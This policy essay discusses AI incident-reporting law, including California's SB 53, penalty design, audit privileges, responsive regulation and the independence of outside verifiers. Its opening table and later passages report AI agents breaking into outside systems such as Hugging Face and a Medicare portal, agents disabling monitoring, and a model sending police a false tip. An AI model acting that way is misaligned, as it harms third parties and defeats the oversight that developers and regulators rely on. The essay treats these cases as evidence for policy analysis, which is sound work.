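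| Incident | How it came to light | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website (May 2026) | Reuters reported it in September | No, according to Mission Local |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal (June) | OpenAI told the Australian government in September | Apparently not, since it injured nobody |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later | No, according to state officials |
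| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip (July) | Anthropic disclosed it about two months later | Apparently not, since it injured nobody |

The German case shows that voluntary disclosure was incomplete, because OpenAI had already been publishing incidents for weeks when Reuters found one it hadn't mentioned. The delays may have been innocent if the companies found these incidents only when they searched old logs, but that would mean their monitoring had missed agents attacking or misusing other people's websites.

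Companies that say nothing may look safer than they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed agents getting into outside systems. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, it noted that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers didn't prove they had had no similar incidents. Arnold and Llerena add that companies attract more scrutiny when they volunteer information. Bonta's lawsuit, for example, cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

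### What outside assessors were allowed to see

The public learned a lot about the agents from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but much less about OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI requested these limits. They excluded most of what a regulator would want to know about the company's precautions.

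Both companies have since offered outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

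This is a big improvement on 18 days of logs. But a company that volunteers access can end it, and an assessor that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, as Gujarat's auditors did to keep their clients.

METR was willing to criticize Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers don't want) was low. METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

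METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR didn't accuse Anthropic of lying or breaking the law. A report can be accurate and still leave readers with too favorable an impression, especially if the company decides what to leave out. Only someone with access to the full version could have noticed this. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outsiders that access, so Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the review and letting METR publish an unflattering result.

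### Why this record can't settle the choice of design

No frontier developer has ever operated under a broad shield from liability for catastrophes, so nobody has observed how one behaves with that protection. Even if Illinois had passed SB 3444, the incidents of 2026 would be little evidence of such a shield's effects. None of them killed 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI and Anthropic could still have faced ordinary lawsuits over all of them.

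The effect of the penalties is also hard to isolate. OpenAI published most of its cases after Hugging Face had exposed the worst one, when journalists, legislators and several attorneys general were already asking questions. A company under that pressure might disclose a lot even without SB 53. OpenAI may also have found the older incidents only because the attack led it to search its logs.

Anthropic also had a legal reason to be open about problems. It sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. A company that hides serious problems from investors before such a sale can face very expensive lawsuits. Anthropic may therefore have made its October disclosures more because of securities law than AI law, or it may have made them out of a sincere commitment to openness.

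There is better evidence that SB 53 got developers to publish documents, which gave the Midas Project something specific to check. The act did much less to reveal accidents, because its definition of an incident excluded nearly all the important ones. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not be reportable there either.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish yearly anonymized summaries of the incidents that developers report to it. If the first summary lists few or no incidents, legislators shouldn't take that as a sign that 2026 was a safe year.

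## How could a law combine protection for honesty with penalties for neglect?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the company's own incident reports, gives other developers a reason to publish less. A combined law would reverse that incentive. A developer that found a failure, reported it promptly and fixed it would pay a smaller penalty than one that didn't report it, and a developer that never looked for failures would also be penalized.

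### Why an ordinary penalty discourages looking

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, show how a simple penalty can discourage a firm from monitoring its employees, even when monitoring reduces violations. In their example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government has a 20% chance of detecting each violation. If the firm does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to 50%. With a $10 million fine per detected violation, the firm's expected fines are $10 million without monitoring and $15 million with it.

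Arlen and Kraakman would set two penalties for the same violation. A firm that failed to monitor, investigate or report would owe a high default penalty, and a firm that did all three would owe a lower one. Each penalty would equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each violation does $4 million of harm, the default penalty is $20 million and the lower penalty is $8 million. The firm now expects to pay $20 million without monitoring and $12 million with it, so it will monitor if that costs less than $8 million.

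Under these penalties, a firm that knows about a violation can expect to pay less by reporting it only if the government has more than a 40% chance of finding out anyway. If the chance is lower, legislators would need to set a higher default penalty.

American prosecutors already use a rough version of this combination. According to Arlen (2022), the United States combines broad corporate liability with rewards for firms that report themselves and cooperate, and has reached more criminal settlements with large companies than any other country. But the number of settlements doesn't show whether companies commit fewer crimes.

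### Protecting the report or the conduct

A law can ensure that reporting a problem doesn't leave a developer worse off, or it can go further and excuse the conduct the developer reported. Excusing the conduct rewards reporting more, but it also reduces the penalty for carelessness and may leave victims without compensation.

The EPA's Audit Policy gives companies only partial protection, since the agency can still collect what a company saved by breaking a rule. An AI law could likewise let a regulator collect the money a developer saved by skipping a test.

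The policy's exclusion for serious harm prevents a company from escaping punishment for a disaster by confessing to it. But in AI, the same exclusion would remove the reward for reporting the incidents that officials most need to know about. Legislators could instead reduce the fine whenever a company reports promptly, with a smaller reduction for more serious harm, and without affecting victims' claims.

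### Limiting the evidence or reducing the fine

A legal privilege could ease developers' fear of lawsuits by keeping their internal findings out of court. Arlen and Kraakman object that a privilege also prevents the government from using those findings against the individuals responsible. A narrower rule, use immunity, would let prosecutors use the findings against individuals but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust this rule, because officials can't forget what they have read in a report.

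The evidence on privileges is mixed. Stafford estimated that a typical hazardous waste facility had a 21% yearly chance of a violation with no audit policy in force and 18% under the federal policy. If its state also made audits privileged, the chance fell to 15%. Adding immunity from penalties raised it to 16%. In these figures, privilege looks somewhat better than immunity.

But the survey that Stoner and Miller discussed found that state audit laws didn't change how much companies audited themselves, so it is hard to explain how a privilege could have reduced violations. States that adopted privileges may have differed in other ways. Hester (2022) concludes that there are still no comprehensive data on whether such privileges encourage good behavior or hinder regulators.

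A sensible compromise would bar victims from using the report itself to prove negligence but let them obtain the underlying logs and test results. This protection is modest, because their lawyers could use the report to work out which logs to request. Reducing the fine would probably do more to encourage reporting, and it wouldn't hide anything from a court.

### Immunity or a presumption of care

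Legislators could also reward good practice with immunity from damages or with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Immunity is worth more to a developer and is easier for its lawyers to rely on. Arlen and Kraakman object that a firm should bear the cost of its accidents even when it has done everything required, because otherwise it will do too much of a dangerous activity. An immune developer could run ten times as many risky tests, each carefully, and leave other people to pay for ten times as many accidents.

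Victims can rebut a presumption, so it leaves some of that cost with the developer, but it may be too weak a reward to change what developers do.

A developer shouldn't get either reward just for reporting an accident promptly, since that is poor evidence that it was careful beforehand. Legislators who want to offer one should reserve it for developers whose precautions an outsider has tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that the case for any liability shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. It warns that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would give companies "something for nothing".

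### What should forfeit protection

*Frontier AI Auditing* models its proposed safe harbors on existing discounts for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. But the safe harbors would protect auditors and good-faith researchers, not developers. A law that extended them to developers would need to specify what conduct forfeits the protection.

- *Falsehood.* A developer that knowingly lies in its report should lose everything. An honest mistake shouldn't count, because a report written in the first few days will probably contain some, but the developer should have to correct it.
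- *Delay.* The EPA requires disclosure within 21 days. Its clock starts when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't gain time by ignoring a warning from an engineer.
- *Recklessness.* If recklessness didn't matter, a developer could take a wild risk and then confess. But its lawyers can't be sure within days whether a court will later call its conduct reckless, and if the answer decides everything, they may advise silence. A reckless developer could therefore lose most of its discount but still owe less than one that hid the incident.
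- *Repetition.* The EPA generally excludes a violation if the same facility had a closely related one within three years. Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake. OpenAI published 19 cases of misbehaving agents in 2026, and under a strict repeat rule most of them might not have qualified. It would be better to withdraw protection only when a developer failed to fix a cause that it had already reported.

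The EPA also excludes violations that companies find through monitoring the law already requires. That makes sense when inspectors see the results anyway. If an AI law required a test but nobody outside the company saw the results, the company would still need a reason to report bad results.

### Starting gently and escalating

The best-known plan for combining leniency with punishment comes from Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if the firm doesn't cooperate. They picture this as a pyramid, with the gentlest and most frequently used measures at the bottom. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their approach arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

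Suppose a developer files a vague incident report. The regulator first calls and asks for the missing details. If the developer refuses, the regulator sends a formal demand with a deadline, then imposes a daily fine, and finally suspends the tests or the model involved. Most developers should cooperate early because they know the penalties will escalate. This saves the regulator's time and avoids treating an honest company like a dishonest one.

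The approach has a weakness when one failure could be catastrophic. A regulator can safely start with a phone call when a report is vague, but not when AI agents are still loose on the internet. The evidence from the paper mills is also discouraging, since warnings that carried no penalty had no detectable effect. Braithwaite lists the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence for responsive regulation, but that review compared broad types of measures, so it can't show that starting gently works better than starting with a fine.

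A more serious objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. Frontier AI looks especially vulnerable because the regulator would deal with the same few companies every week, depend on them for technical information, and employ people who might hope to work for them. The regulator might also never dare to suspend a model that millions of businesses use, and its milder threats would lose force once developers realized this.

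Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this problem and wanted to give public interest groups a formal role. In a later overview, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite warns that without a third party "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". For AI, a law could let accredited watchdogs read unredacted incident reports and require the attorney general to answer their complaints in writing. Under such a law, the Midas Project would have received an answer to its complaints about OpenAI. Watchdogs can be captured too, particularly if AI companies fund them, so accrediting several would be safer than relying on one.

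Smaller sanctions near the top of the pyramid would also help. A regulator that hesitates to withdraw a model from every customer might still halt one kind of internal test for a month.

### One incident under four rules

Suppose a developer is testing how well its agents can hack, and an engineer discovers that the agents have reached computers at several outside companies and done $20 million of damage. The law requires secure test environments, but the developer's had been insecure for 30 days. The developer fixes it immediately and has 15 days to report.

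It can report on day 10 or stay silent for 90 days. If it stays silent, a victim or an employee may expose the incident on day 90, when the report is 75 days late. Otherwise nobody ever finds out. Victims who learn what happened recover all their losses, unless a shield prevents it.

- *Document-based shield:* The developer is immune because it published a safety protocol and followed it. This resembles Illinois's SB 3444, but without that bill's minimum level of harm.
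- *One capped fine:* A court treats the whole episode as one violation and imposes a $1 million fine.
- *Daily fine:* The developer owes $1 million for each day that the test environment was insecure and each day that the report is late.
- *Combined rule:* The daily fines are the same, but a developer that reports on time owes nothing for the insecure environment. It still has to compensate the victims.

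The table shows the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Reports on day 10 | Silent, 10% chance of exposure | Silent, 20% chance | Silent, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-based shield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One capped fine | 21 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Daily fine | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Combined rule | 20 | 12.5 | 25 | 62.5 |

Under the shield, the developer has no legal reason to report, and fear of bad publicity would probably keep it quiet. With one capped fine, silence is cheaper than reporting unless exposure is certain. With the daily fine, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 40%, because an honest developer must admit to a violation that costs it $30 million. Under the combined rule, reporting is cheaper once the chance of exposure is above 16%, although the fines for silence are no higher than under the daily fine.

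The next table shows what the victims receive on average, in millions of dollars, if the developer chooses whatever is cheaper for it.

| Rule | 10% chance of exposure | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-based shield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One capped fine | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Daily fine | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Combined rule | 2 | 20 | 20 |

These figures leave out another benefit of an early report, which is that victims can change stolen passwords before anyone uses them again.

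At a 10% chance of exposure, all four rules fail. Legislators could cap the compensation owed by developers that report on time. If the cap were $10 million, reporting would cost less than silence, and victims would receive $10 million instead of an average of $2 million, because without a report they would usually never learn whom to sue. But raising the fine for a late report to $3 million a day would also make reporting cheaper than silence, and victims would receive the full $20 million. A cap therefore makes sense only if legislators can't make that fine large enough.

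The combined rule gives developers less reason to secure their test environments, because it forgives the $30 million fine. Legislators can limit this effect by forgiving only part of the fine. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the state could still collect $4 million from a developer that reported, and reporting would still cost slightly less than staying silent.

### A developer that avoids looking

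The combined rule works only if the developer knows about the incident. Suppose it would cost $2 million to search old logs, with a 20% chance of finding an incident like the one above. Searching, and reporting any incident it found, would cost the developer $6 million on average. If it doesn't search, it never discovers the incident, so the reporting deadline never starts and it can't owe a fine for reporting late. It would therefore search only if the chance of exposure were above 60%.

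If the deadline instead started when a reasonable developer would have found the incident, the necessary chance would fall to 24%. That is a big improvement, but courts would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have noticed, and a developer that kept no logs could leave them with little evidence.

The law should therefore also require developers to keep and search their logs, and separately fine those that don't, even if nothing has gone wrong. A developer that searched properly and missed an incident should keep its protection. Arlen and Kraakman would likewise give the lower penalty to a firm that monitored well but didn't detect a violation.

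### A flood of trivial reports

If reporting brings protection, developers may report everything. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. That is roughly 1,100 a year, and the EPA now processes routine disclosures automatically. A developer running thousands of agents might record 1,100 minor faults in a day and could hide a serious incident among them.

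An AI regulator could let developers report minor faults in a monthly file but require a separate report for anything that affected an outside computer, disabled monitoring or exposed model weights. Protection should cover only what a report clearly describes. If a developer mentioned a break-in only on page 900 of the monthly file, it should owe the same fine as if it hadn't reported the break-in at all. The regulator would still need to check a random sample of the minor faults, since developers would decide which ones to call minor.

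### A verifier that depends on its client

An outside verifier can catch a developer that hides incidents, but perhaps not if the developer chooses and pays the verifier. The factory auditors in Gujarat lied much less when someone else chose and paid them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, but developers would still hire them.

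Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this limit would be hard to apply in an industry with so few companies. It lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, large business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry, but doesn't choose among them because there is little evidence.

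Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses up to the limit of their policies. An insurer that covers the first $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $2 billion or $200 billion of damage. A levy that pays for verifiers assigned by a public body seems better for catastrophic risks. But the public body might assign an incompetent verifier, or a hostile one to punish a company that the government dislikes. Letting a developer reject one assigned verifier, if it publishes its reasons, would reduce that danger without letting the developer shop for a lenient one.

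The verifiers also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a body modeled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to revoke verifiers' accreditation. The financial body's inspections have repeatedly found auditors completing checklists without proper scrutiny, so the AI body would need to repeat some audits itself.

Verifiers also need some protection from lawsuits. A small audit firm could refuse to examine the most dangerous models for fear that a developer would sue over a critical report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting auditors who follow established best practices, as long as this doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for the same harm.

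### A harm too large for any fine

Suppose a developer worth $5 billion discovers that its model has caused $50 billion of damage. It loses everything if it reports the damage, but only $2.5 billion on average if it stays silent and has a 50% chance of exposure. Raising the fine can't change this, because the developer has nothing left to pay it with. The same problem arises with harms smaller than catastrophes. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they had done.

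A large enough discount could still persuade the developer to report. If it could keep $3 billion by reporting within 24 hours, reporting would cost it $2 billion, which is less than staying silent would. But the victims would lose up to $3 billion that they could otherwise collect. That loss might be worthwhile if a day's warning would let hospitals or power companies prevent far greater damage, but not if the harm were already complete.

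Legislators could also target individuals, who have something to lose even when the company doesn't. Executives who knowingly hid such an incident could face prison, while employees who reported it could receive legal protection and a reward. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests bounties for whistleblowers as one way to learn what a company has left out of an audit. Such rewards also make exposure more likely, so every fine in the worked example becomes a stronger deterrent.

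Penalties are most useful before an accident. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that when a disaster would bankrupt a firm, the government should regularly inspect the firm's monitoring and punish any shortcomings it finds. A $50 million fine for an insecure test environment matters to a developer that is still solvent. For the most dangerous tests, the government could also forbid the developer to begin until a verifier has tried and failed to break out of the environment.
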